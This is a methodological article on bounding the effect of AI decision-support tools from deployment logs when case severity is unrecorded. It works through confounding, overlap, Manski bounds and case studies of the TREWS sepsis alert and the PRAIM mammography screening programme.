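# Bounding the effect of AI-assisted decisions from deployment logs when case severity is unobserved

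## The question, the logs and a worked data set

An organisation that uses an AI model on cases such as patients, loan applications or network faults usually keeps a deployment log. For each case, the log records the model's input and output, what people did next and the outcome, often with gaps. At some point a board, an insurer or a regulator will want to know whether the model improved outcomes. Comparing the cases where people used the model with those where they did not can give an estimate that is far off, or even has the wrong sign, if the people deciding when to use the model could see how severe a case was and the log does not record it. Statisticians and economists have methods for this situation. Many give a range for the effect rather than a single figure, and all rest on assumptions that someone who knows the deployment has to defend.

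Evaluations often don't measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of hospital alerts for sepsis, covers 11 studies, only three of which examined patient outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy is a poor substitute for outcomes because an alert can be right every time and still change nothing, either because the doctor had already noticed the sepsis or because nobody acted on the alert.

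### Potential outcomes and confounding

The exposure, T, is the event whose effect is in question, with T = 1 if it happened in a given case and T = 0 if it did not. In a deployment log, the exposure might be the model being available, being used, giving a certain output, or having its output accepted. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the case ended badly and 0 if it ended well. Each case has two potential outcomes: Y(1), how it would end with the exposure, and Y(0), how the same case would end without it. The effect on that case is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over a stated set of cases. Because a bad ending counts as 1, a negative effect is an improvement.

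The potential-outcomes notation goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Nobody observes both potential outcomes of one case, so we have to use the unexposed cases to estimate what would have happened to the exposed cases without exposure. That estimate may be poor. Confounding occurs when exposure and outcome share a common cause, so that their association differs from the effect. In deployment logs, the common cause of most concern is severity, S, which is the part of how bad a case was before the decision that the logged variables, X, do not capture.

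An invented example shows how much unrecorded severity can distort a comparison of outcomes with and without an AI model. A company's engineers can ask the model for help with network outages, and the bad outcome is an outage that lasts more than a day. Of 200 outages, 100 are severe and 100 are mild. Without the model, 60% of severe outages and 10% of mild ones would last more than a day. With it, 50% and 5% would. The model therefore helps in both groups, by 7.5 percentage points on average. But the engineers use it mostly for severe outages, in 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 outages where they use it, 41 last more than a day, compared with 20 of the other 100. If the log doesn't record severity, the model appears to about double the rate of long outages.

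Suppose that a second company lets its model handle routine outages and keeps the hard ones for senior staff. The model adds 5 percentage points to the risk that an outage lasts more than a day, for severe and mild outages alike. It works on 20 severe outages and 80 mild ones, and 25 of these last more than a day, compared with 50 of the 100 outages that staff handle alone. To management, the model therefore appears to halve the risk.

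Both results follow from a single identity. Writing E for an average, and a vertical bar for "among cases where":

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + ( E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0] )

The left side is the raw difference, which can be computed from the log. On the right, the term before the brackets is the average effect among the exposed cases. The bracketed term is the confounding, or how much worse the exposed cases would have fared than the unexposed ones if neither group had been exposed. At the first company, the raw difference of +21 points is the sum of a −9 point effect on the outages where engineers used the model (mostly severe ones, where the model helps more) and a baseline difference of +30. At the second company, the effect is +5 and the baseline difference is −30, which gives −25. How much of the raw difference comes from each term can't be determined from the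 log.

### Identification and overlap

Data and assumptions together identify an effect when unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Identification does not depend on sample size. If the first company collected a million more outages, it would know its 41% and 20% more precisely, but that would not narrow down the effect. If it started recording severity instead, even 200 cases would help a lot, because it could compare severe outages with severe ones and mild with mild, then average the two differences.

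Comparing similar cases in this way identifies the average effect under three conditions. First, among cases with the same logged variables X, exposure must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, which means that no severity remains hidden. Second, the exposure must mean the same thing in every case, so that each case has one Y(1) and one Y(0). Third, similar cases must occur both with and without the exposure (overlap). If the engineers had taken every severe outage to the model, the log would contain no severe outage handled without it, and adjustment could not replace the missing comparison.

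An analyst can check overlap on the logged variables from the logs, but not overlap on severity, because the logs do not record it. Two patients with identical charts may look quite different to the nurse beside them, and staff may always act on patients who look like one and never on those who look like the other. When the conditions fail, the effect is usually only partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions confine it to a range, or bounds, rather than a single value.

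### A sepsis alert at five hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, and hospitals want early warning because early antibiotics help. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a machine-learning model that monitors the electronic health record and raises an alert when a patient appears to have sepsis or to be developing it. A doctor or other senior clinician then opens a page in the record and enters an evaluation that either confirms sepsis or does not.

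Clinicians used TREWS a good deal. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of their experiences with the system, reports that it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years at three community and two academic hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

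The counts for the worked calculation come from Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, in *Nature Medicine*. Of the 590,736 patients TREWS monitored at five hospitals during the study, they analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics, to see whether patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study is four years old and doesn't show how hospitals use such systems today, but it suits a calculation because exposure and outcome are both yes-or-no events and the published numbers include counts for all four combinations.

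| | Confirmed within 3 hours (T = 1) | Not confirmed within 3 hours (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Deaths in hospital | 617 | 509 |
| Mortality | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Organ-failure score | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Raised lactate | 74.9% | 61.3% |

The raw difference in mortality is −4.54 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −6.4 to −2.7 from the usual formula for two proportions. Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' presentation and the recorded severity of their illness, and estimated a difference of −3.34 points, with an interval of −5.10 to −1.67. This is a relative reduction in mortality of 18.7%.

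Adjustment removed about a quarter of the raw gap, so judging by the logged variables, the confirmed patients were on balance at lower risk from the start. The adjusted figure can't show whether accounting for the unlogged variables would shrink the gap further, eliminate it or widen it. Its interval doesn't help either, because it reflects only sampling error and would shrink towards −3.34 in a larger study however much confounding remained. For confounding to explain the whole raw gap, the confirmed patients would have needed a 14.6% risk of death even without prompt confirmation, compared with the 19.2% death rate among patients who actually went without it. That is a sizeable difference in baseline risk, but not an implausible one between two groups of hospital patients whom clinicians sorted by hand.

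Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that the researchers themselves call the result an association, not a causal effect, because it is hard to control for everything else that affects survival. The article gives the example of a ward with too few staff or too many patients, where alerts wait longer and patients may die more often whether or not anyone answers the alert. Roy Adams, the study's lead author, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as they could. An overstretched ward is not part of a patient's severity, but it also confounds the comparison, and an analyst who considers only how ill patients were will miss it.

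### What the two groups have in common, and what they don't

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study concerns the effect of confirmation. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of deployment, meaning whether a hospital with TREWS loses fewer patients than the same hospital without it. Overlap fails completely for that question, because the data contain no patients the system was not monitoring. The two effects could easily differ. If the clinicians who confirm promptly are those who would have spotted the sepsis anyway, the gap in the table would reflect lives saved by prompt recognition, but switching the system off would harm no one. The gap could also understate the effect of deployment, if an alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient without clicking the button. That patient counts as unconfirmed, so the benefit from the alert lowers mortality in the comparison group.

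A study of deployment needs hospitals or periods without the model. One such study exists for a different system, the Advance Alert Monitor, which warns of deterioration in patients on ordinary wards. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's staggered introduction at 19 hospitals. Patients who triggered an alert where the system was live had 0.84 times the 30-day mortality of patients at hospitals that did not yet have it. This comparison is also confounded, but by differences between hospitals and periods rather than by clinicians' reactions to individual patients.

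The comparison group in the TREWS study is also a mixture. It contains patients whose alert nobody opened, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed in the fourth hour or later, and patients whose alert a clinician read and dismissed. In the earlier two-year figures, clinicians never evaluated 11% of all alerts and evaluated another 16% only after three hours. Most of those alerts were for patients without confirmed sepsis, so the percentages give only a rough idea of the make-up of the 2,657 patients in the comparison group. Because "not confirmed within three hours" covers several different exposures, Y(0) is not well defined. A patient whose doctor read the alert and disagreed has had different care from one whose alert was never read. Severity is also probably related to each exposure in a different way. A neglected alert suggests a busy ward, whereas a dismissed alert suggests a patient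 who didn't look septic, perhaps because the illness was mild or perhaps because it was an odd presentation of something serious.

The study included only patients who turned out to have sepsis and received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. Both things happen after the alert, and confirmation may affect both. A clinician who confirms sepsis will generally order antibiotics, so a mildly ill patient could enter the study because of the confirmation, when an identical patient with an unread alert would have recovered without antibiotics and never appeared in the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of the 4,220 confirmed patients were of this kind and that 20 of them died. Without them, the confirmed group has 597 deaths among 3,820 patients, or 15.6%, and the raw gap shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 3.5. The inclusion rule also excludes patients who died before anyone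 noticed the sepsis or started antibiotics. These patients most likely come from the unconfirmed group, so excluding them makes late confirmation look safer than it is. Adjusting for variables measured at the time of the alert fixes neither problem, because the selection happens afterwards.

### Which way does severity run?

An analyst can often guess the direction of the bias. If staff save a tool for desperate cases, for example, a raw comparison will make it look worse than it is, as it did for the engineers. That isn't possible here, because two standard measures of how ill the patients were give conflicting results. The organ-failure score in the table, for which higher is worse, was slightly lower among the confirmed patients than among the others (4.0 against 4.3). But raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, was considerably more common among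 the confirmed patients (74.9% against 61.3%).

The lactate figures may partly depend on clinicians' decisions. Raised lactate appears in a record only if somebody ordered the test, and doctors order it when they suspect sepsis. If untested patients are counted as not having raised lactate, part of the 13.6-point gap could reflect how often doctors suspected sepsis rather than how ill the patients were.

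Hidden severity could bias the estimate in either direction. Clinicians may be quicker to confirm alerts for patients who look very ill, in which case the confirmed group would have more hidden severity and the true benefit of confirmation would be larger than 3.34 points. Or they may quickly confirm textbook cases, such as a feverish patient with an obvious infection, and hesitate over frail patients with several illnesses, whose sepsis is harder to recognise and more often fatal. The unconfirmed group would then have more hidden severity, which would account for some or all of the apparent benefit. Adjustment shrank the gap, which weakly supports the second explanation, but hidden causes need not bias the estimate in the same direction as recorded ones.

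### The evidence on TREWS in 2026

The case that TREWS saves lives still depends heavily on the 2022 comparison. Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to 31 May 2026 for studies that compared AI decision support in live use with ordinary care in general medicine for adults. They found nine, six of them randomised trials. The only one on TREWS is the 2022 study, which they rate as at serious risk of bias from confounding. They also declined to pool its mortality result with that of another sepsis alert because the TREWS comparison is "defined by a post-alert clinician behaviour", while the other study compared outcomes after the alert's introduction with a modelled forecast of outcomes without it. The two results estimate different effects, so their average would not estimate any effect of interest.

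The system has since become a commercial product. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared a sepsis monitor from the company Bayesian Health on 30 April, and in September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment for it. Medical Device Network identifies the monitor as part of TREWS. The FDA's summary describes a validation study of 7,732 hospital encounters, in which physicians reviewed the possible sepsis cases afterwards, rather than the *Nature Medicine* study, whose results Medical Device Network credits for the clearance. The device flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset, and 11.7% of its flags were correct. Its sensitivity fell short of the target set in advance, but the FDA cleared it on its overall performance, judging it equivalent to a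 sepsis score already on the market. The summary contains no data on whether patients lived or died. This is not a fault in the clearance, which was for a device that helps to detect sepsis, but the question about outcomes remains as open as it was in 2022.

Retellings of the 2022 result tend to make stronger claims than the original. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* refers to a prospective multisite "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", although the study did not assign patients to groups. The trade magazine 24x7, drawing on a Johns Hopkins press release, reports that the system has cut hospital deaths by nearly 20%. The study compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they did not. These retellings present the difference as an effect of installing the software, which changes the exposure from confirmation to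 deployment.

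## Finding where severity enters

An analyst can study four possible exposures in a deployment log: availability, use, output and acceptance. Each has its own effect, and severity influences each through a different path, so the analyst has to choose one exposure before computing anything.

The effects can differ a lot in size even when the model helps in only one way. Suppose a model is available for 1,000 cases, staff use it on 600, it flags 200 of those, and staff act on 100 of the flags. Acting on a flag cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points, and the model has no other effect. The model then prevents 10 bad outcomes, which is an effect of −10 points among the accepted flags (the figure a vendor might quote), −5 among the flagged cases, about −1.7 among the cases where staff used the model, and −1 among all 1,000 (the figure a finance director might measure).

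Real systems rarely follow this arithmetic. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large academic health system. When the AI detects a clot, the software moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. The patient may therefore get an earlier diagnosis even if the radiologist would have found the clot unaided, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone accepting the AI's output. This violates the assumption, stated in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. The assumption fails whenever a recommendation changes the timing of an action or the effort behind it.

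### Availability and use

For availability, T = 1 if the model was available when the case arrived. Its effect is the effect of deployment on all cases at the site, including those where nobody consults the model. This is usually what a board wants to know. Availability is also the exposure that severity is least likely to affect, because one patient's condition doesn't determine when a hospital installs software.

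Severity can still enter through the organisation. Managers may install a model first where the cases are hardest, other sites may start referring difficult cases to the site that has it, and the mix of cases may change over time. In the lung-clot study, eight sites received the AI on different dates between August 2019 and July 2022. The number of scans rose by 16%, and patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. If doctors had begun scanning less ill patients, mortality should have fallen even without the AI, so the flat rate would conceal harm. If the patients had become sicker, it would conceal a benefit.

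Some organisations decide case by case whether to show the model's advice. Analysing the effect of showing it requires the usual conditions of overlap and no hidden confounding, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies to the decision to show the advice.

When the treatment is use of the model, T = 1 if someone put the case through the model or opened its output. The effect compares the same case with and without that step, at a site that has the model either way. Severity can directly affect T because the person choosing whether to use the model is looking at the case. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants. The difficulty of a code repository, or a developer's familiarity with it, may affect both which assistant the developer uses and whether the resulting patch works.

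Use is also hard to measure from a log that records only agreement, because people who use the AI differently can agree with it equally often. In the lung-clot data, radiologists who moved the cursor over 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least were bypassing the AI and those who hovered most were vetting it.

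Even without confounding, comparing one person's assisted and unassisted cases may not give the effect of having the model, because earlier use changes how people decide without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect", which compares how experienced users do after losing the model with how the same people would do if they had never had it. Suppose that 10% of cases end badly for staff who have never had the model, 8% for experienced users with it and 13% for experienced users without it. Comparing experienced users' cases with and without the model would give a benefit of 5 percentage points, but adopting the model reduced bad outcomes by only 2 points, and the other 3 reflect lost skill. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only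 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

### Output and acceptance

When the exposure is the model's output, T = 1 if the model gave a certain result, such as a flag, and T = 0 if it gave another. The effect compares how the same case would end under each result, with the model in use both times. Severity can affect the output only through the model's inputs so, as discussed below, output is the only exposure whose causes an organisation could log completely.

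For acceptance, T = 1 if the person followed the output. An analyst should define this effect separately for each output, because following a flag and following an all-clear are opposite actions. Radiologists in the lung-clot study agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones, and averaging across positive and negative findings would not describe a decision that anyone faces.

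Severity affects whether a person accepts the model's output through whatever the person can see and the model doesn't receive. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* treats this private information as a common cause of the decision and the outcome. A doctor who overrules an all-clear because the patient is grey and sweating is responding to severity, and if the patient dies, the death counts as evidence against overruling. Severity can affect confirmation of a TREWS alert in the same way. A decision that matches the output also doesn't show that the doctor accepted it, because the doctor might have made the same decision without it. Distinguishing acceptance from coincidental agreement requires a record of the doctor's judgement from before the output appeared.

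### Complete inputs remove the confounding and the overlap

V denotes everything the model received for a case, including text, images, measurements, retrieved documents and instructions. Once V is fixed, nothing else about the case can change the output. A patient may be far sicker than the chart suggests, but the model has only the chart. So if the log holds V, the output is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same V, and hidden severity does not confound its effect. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) builds an estimator on this property. One of its examples is a classifier that takes a medical image and returns "disease" or "no disease".

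Such a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the log contains no two cases that share V and differ in output. Conditioning on V therefore removes the confounding, but overlap fails for every case and the analyst has no comparisons left. Random sampling in the model's answers can restore some comparisons, as can comparing cases close to either side of a cut-off.

Adjusting for less than V also appears to restore overlap, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose a triage model reads nurses' notes, and the log keeps only a code for the patient's complaint. Of 1,000 patients with the code for chest pain, 200 have a note that mentions pain spreading to the arm. Their risk of a bad outcome is 30%, and the risk for the other 800 is 5%. The model flags 160 of the 200, and also flags 40 of the 800 because of wording unrelated to risk. Nobody reads the flags, so they have no effect.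 Even so, 50 of the 200 flagged patients have a bad outcome (25%), compared with 50 of the 800 unflagged patients (6.25%). Adjusting for the code doesn't change this difference, because every patient has the same code, so the flag appears to raise the risk by 18.75 percentage points.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, derive the size of this bias for text that records only part of a patient's condition. Their concern is medical chatbots whose developers train them on full clinical records and whose users then type in a few symptoms, but the formula fits an incomplete log equally well. Let W be the part of the input that the log keeps, and let m₁(V) and m₀(V) be the average outcomes with and without the exposure among cases with full input V. Then:

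bias = ( E[m₁(V) | T=1, W] − E[m₁(V) | W] ) − ( E[m₀(V) | T=0, W] − E[m₀(V) | W] )

The first bracket is how far the exposed cases differ from the average case with the same W, and the second is the same comparison for the unexposed cases. In the triage example, the average risk is 25% among flagged patients, 6.25% among unflagged ones and 10% overall. The brackets are therefore +15 and −3.75 points, and the bias is the difference between them, 18.75 points. The formula also implies that a log can omit parts of the input that are unrelated to the outcome, or that never changed the output, without causing bias, though it is hard to know which parts those are.

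An organisation may discard images because they are large, or free text because it contains personal data. A system that adds retrieved documents or a customer's history to a prompt may store only what the user typed. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the log includes every input that affects the model at the time of use. They point out that developers can often store prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool calls, so the assumption is realistic for a system built with evaluation in mind, but few analysts will inherit such a log.

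*Mind the Gap* (2023) considers a different way around the lack of overlap. People don't always follow a recommendation, so similar cases with the same recommendation may still receive different treatment. The analyst can then study the treatment instead of the recommendation. But this requires that the human decision be unconfounded given the logged variables, and hidden severity breaks that assumption because it also affects how people decide.

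### Conversations

When a person and a model exchange several messages, severity can influence the exposure through the length of the conversation, even if the model's recommendation on each turn doesn't depend on severity. For example, a support assistant might recommend escalation independently on each turn with a probability of 20%, whatever the user writes. Suppose users with a mild fault leave after one turn and users with a severe fault stay for five. If the exposure is "the assistant recommended escalation at some point", it occurs in 20% of mild cases and 67% of severe ones (1 − 0.8⁵).

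Ordinary adjustment does not work well for the number of turns or the content of later messages. A user may stop writing because the first reply solved the problem, so adjusting for these variables removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure, but leaving them out allows severity to confound the estimate. Statistical methods for sequences of exposures compare cases turn by turn among those with the same history so far. These methods need the complete transcript and overlap at every turn, and after two or three messages hardly any two conversations have the same history.

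The difficulty is smaller if the exposure is one output at one turn. If the log contains everything the model received up to that point, the earlier argument applies unchanged, including its problem with overlap. The argument does not cover whole conversations, because in repeated or adaptive use the output generally still depends on the user's hidden state after accounting for the starting context and the choice of model. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their framework to single-round generation for this reason.

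### A screening programme where radiologists chose

In PRAIM, a study of breast screening in Germany, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI, and the AI's output was recorded whether or not they used it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women who attended 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either found something suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall her. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the report through a viewer made by the company Vara, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. The outcome is a detected cancer, so a higher rate is better, and severity here means whether a woman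 has a cancer to find.

Vara's software processed every examination. It tagged the 57% it rated highly unsuspicious as "normal" and marked about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of these suspicious examinations to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look.

All four exposures occur in the same study. The AI was available at the sites, radiologists used it for 56% of the women, and 3,959 examinations in the AI group met the threshold for the safety net. The alert appeared in 2,233 of these, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The 204 diagnoses do not by themselves measure the effect of accepting the alert, because a woman whose radiologist rejects it will often have no further tests. Any cancer she has will be missing from the data until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it.

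The crude detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a relative difference of about 8%. But the AI had tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned why from feedback sessions with radiologists, held during data collection. The tag appeared in the worklist, so radiologists could see it before choosing a viewer. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, which helps with suspicious images, and because conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their annotations in the same program. They weren't trying to favour either group, but the control group ended up with a higher share of women who had cancer.

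The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. The new analysis adjusted for the AI's tag and the "reader set" (the radiologists who read the examination), and gave most weight to examinations with similar chances of being in either group. After adjustment, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a relative difference of +17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), which was more than double the apparent benefit before adjustment.

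The published counts allow a rough check by hand.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a normal tag | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers detected among them | 20 | 25 |
| Examinations without a normal tag | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Cancers detected among them | 1,659 | 1,177 |
| Detected per 1,000 without a normal tag | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Nearly all the cancers were in examinations without a normal tag, and among those the detection rate was 25% higher in the AI group. Weighting the tagged and untagged rates by their proportions in the whole study gives 6.9 per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without, a difference of 23%. The published figure of 17.6% need not match this, because it also balances the reader sets and gives more weight to examinations that could have been read either with or without AI. Both figures are well above the crude difference of 8%.

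Adjusting for the tag may not be enough, because the study assigned each examination to a group by where the radiologist submitted the report. A radiologist could open an examination in Vara's viewer, notice something worrying and move to the program with the better zoom. That would put cancers in the control group for a reason the tag doesn't capture, and make the AI look less useful than it is. The tag would be enough, despite being an imperfect sign of cancer, if radiologists chose a viewer from the worklist before seeing any images, because they could then base the choice only on the tag.

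The counts also show a possible bias in the AI's favour. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group met the threshold for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If a quarter of such examinations held a detectable cancer (an invented figure), the extra 0.4 points would account for about 1 cancer per 1,000, or a third of the gap between 15.7 and 12.5 per 1,000. The imbalance may only reflect differences between sites and radiologists, which the weighting already handles. The public PRAIM data set includes a safety-net field, so anyone can test this by adding the field to the adjustment.

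The comparison group is also flawed, because some of its "unassisted" readings had slight help from the AI. A radiologist who finished the examinations tagged normal and then changed software knew that the AI hadn't cleared the remaining ones.

### What the placebo analysis can rule out

Eisemann and colleagues tested for residual confounding by replacing AI use with a placebo intervention, which cannot affect detection, and rerunning the analysis. Without bias, the estimated difference should be about zero. It was +0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%, and they take this as a sign that there is no residual confounding.

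The interval is too wide to support that. A bias of +11.6% would reduce the estimated benefit from 17.6% to about 5% (1.176 ÷ 1.116 = 1.05), and a bias of −9.9% would put the true benefit at about 31%. The result makes a very large bias unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Eisemann and colleagues also built the placebo under all the assumptions of their model, in which the reader set and the tag are the confounders that need adjustment. A placebo that follows only those two variables reproduces the reading behaviour that the analysis already corrects for, so it cannot reveal the influence of something that a radiologist noticed in the images and nobody recorded.

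The estimate stayed at 17.6% when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist. The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it assigned AI-supported or standard reading at random instead of leaving the choice to radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's results on cancers that emerge between screenings. The trial's earlier results, as cited by Eisemann and colleagues, showed 20% higher detection, with an interval from about zero to 50%. MASAI used AI differently from PRAIM, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read an examination. Still, severity couldn't influence which type of reading was assigned, so the similar figure makes the PRAIM estimate easier to believe. This outside support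 is especially welcome because Vara funded PRAIM and took part in its design and writing.

### A model's score as a measure of severity

The PRAIM researchers could correct for radiologists' choices about when to use the software only because it had assessed every examination, including those where they didn't use it. Across both groups, radiologists found 14.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the software hadn't tagged as normal and 0.17 per 1,000 that it had, a ratio of more than 80. Few variables in an ordinary log separate cases so well. Any organisation can get a similar measure by running its model on cases where staff don't consult it and recording what it would have shown, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment.

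A score measures severity only partially, because it can't reflect anything missing from the inputs, such as how a patient looks to the nurse, and it is wrong about some cases even when the inputs are complete. Of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists detected in PRAIM, 45 were in examinations with a normal tag. Reducing the score to a yes-or-no tag loses more information. Vara's software produces a number between 0 and 1, but the main analysis used only the tag, which doesn't distinguish a slightly uncertain image from a highly suspicious one.

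The score also has to come from inputs that predate the exposure. If a hospital scores a chart that includes tests a doctor ordered after seeing an alert, the score is partly a result of the alert, and adjusting for it can hide some of the effect. Scores from different versions of a model may mean different things, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study.

### Fields to log

The PRAIM data set is a good pattern to copy. It has separate columns for whether radiologists used the viewer, the AI's prediction, each reader's identity and initial conclusion, and whether the safety net was triggered, shown and accepted. It lacks the raw score and any record of switches between viewers.

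For any exposure, a log needs the time of each event, the variables known before the exposure, the model's version and raw score for every case, and an outcome that staff measure the same way for exposed and unexposed cases. The other fields needed depend on the exposure.

- Availability: the site and team, the dates when the model went live or was down, comparable records from before the launch and from sites without the model, how each case arrived (including transfers), and any change in the rules for accepting cases.
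- Use: who handled the case, who chose whether to use the model, what that person could see before choosing, when they opened the output, how much they had used the model before, and a brief reason for using it or not.
- Output: the full input as the model received it, with images, instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns; the output itself; the cut-off in force; the sampling settings; and whether anyone saw the result.
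- Acceptance: the person's own judgement before the output appeared, what the output was and when they saw it, what they did next and when, their reason for overruling it, and later follow-up of the cases in which they did.

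## Bounds from the logs alone and from assumptions about direction

A deployment log shows at most one of the two potential outcomes of each case. Without assuming anything about severity, an analyst can fill in the missing outcomes with the values most favourable to the model, then with the least favourable, and report the range between the two results. Charles Manski introduced these no-assumption bounds in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). They are wide, but comparing them with any narrower range shows how much of the narrowing comes from assumptions.

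### Filling in the unseen outcomes

In the TREWS data, 617 of the 4,220 promptly confirmed patients died, as did 509 of the other 2,657. If clinicians had promptly confirmed all 6,877 patients, the same 617 would still have died, along with anywhere from none to all of the other 2,657, so total deaths would lie between 617 and 3,274 (9.0% to 47.6%). If clinicians had promptly confirmed nobody, the total would lie between 509 and 509 + 4,220 = 4,729 (7.4% to 68.8%).

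The greatest possible benefit is the fewest possible deaths with confirmation minus the most possible without it, which is 617 − 4,729 = −4,112 deaths, or −59.8 percentage points. The greatest possible harm is the most possible deaths with confirmation minus the fewest possible without it, which is 3,274 − 509 = +2,765 deaths, or +40.2 points. The average effect of confirmation on death therefore lies between −59.8 and +40.2 points.

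Writing P for the share of all cases, the general formulas are:

lower limit = −P(T=1, Y=0) − P(T=0, Y=1)

upper limit = P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0, Y=0)

The lower limit counts the confirmed patients who survived (3,603) and the unconfirmed patients who died (509), because these are the only patients whom confirmation could have saved. The upper limit counts everyone else. Every case falls into exactly one of the four groups, so the four shares add up to 100% and the limits are always 100 percentage points apart.

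The range always includes zero, so the logs alone can never show whether the exposure helped or harmed. The range would be as wide with ten million cases as with ten. Recording more about each case doesn't narrow it either, because the width is also 1 within any group of similar patients, and averaging the groups' limits gives exactly the overall limits.

### Assuming that the exposure never harms

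To narrow the range, the analyst has to rule out some possible values of the missing outcomes. One option is to assume that confirmation never causes a death, so that Y(1) ≤ Y(0) for every patient. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call this assumption monotone treatment response.

Under the assumption, the effect is zero for 2,765 patients, because the 617 who died despite confirmation would also have died without it, and the 2,148 who survived without confirmation would also have survived with it. Survival might have depended on confirmation for all of the remaining 4,112 patients or for none of them, so the range becomes −59.8 to 0. The new upper limit follows from the assumption alone.

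### Assuming which group was sicker

Monotone treatment selection is an assumption about how the groups differ, and allows the exposure to have any effect on an individual case. Suppose that the confirmed patients were at least as sick as the others, in the sense that they would have had at least as high a death rate if clinicians had confirmed everyone, and also if clinicians had confirmed no one:

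E[Y(1) | T=1] ≥ E[Y(1) | T=0] and E[Y(0) | T=1] ≥ E[Y(0) | T=0]

Among the confirmed patients, 14.6% died. Under the assumption, the others would have died at no higher a rate if confirmed, so the death rate with everyone confirmed is at most 14.6%. Among the unconfirmed patients, 19.2% died. The confirmed patients would have died at no lower a rate without confirmation, so the death rate with nobody confirmed is at least 19.2%. The effect is therefore at most 14.6 − 19.2, which is −4.5 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The assumption doesn't limit how much larger the benefit could be, so the range is −59.8 to −4.5 points.

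If the confirmed patients are instead no sicker than the others, both inequalities reverse. The death rate with everyone confirmed is at least 14.6%, the rate with nobody confirmed is at most 19.2%, and the effect is between −4.5 and +40.2 percentage points.

The raw difference of −4.5 is an endpoint of both intervals because it is the effect if the two groups were equally sick, the only case both assumptions allow.

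Combining "at most as sick" with "never causes a death" gives a range of −4.5 to 0. At the favourable end, confirming everyone rather than no one would have prevented about 312 deaths among the 6,877 patients. Adding "never causes a death" to "at least as sick" changes nothing, because the range from "at least as sick" alone is already below zero.

| Assumption | Effect of confirmation on deaths, in percentage points |
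|---|---|
| None | −59.8 to +40.2 |
| Confirmation never causes a death | −59.8 to 0 |
| Confirmed patients at least as sick | −59.8 to −4.5 |
| Confirmed patients at most as sick | −4.5 to +40.2 |
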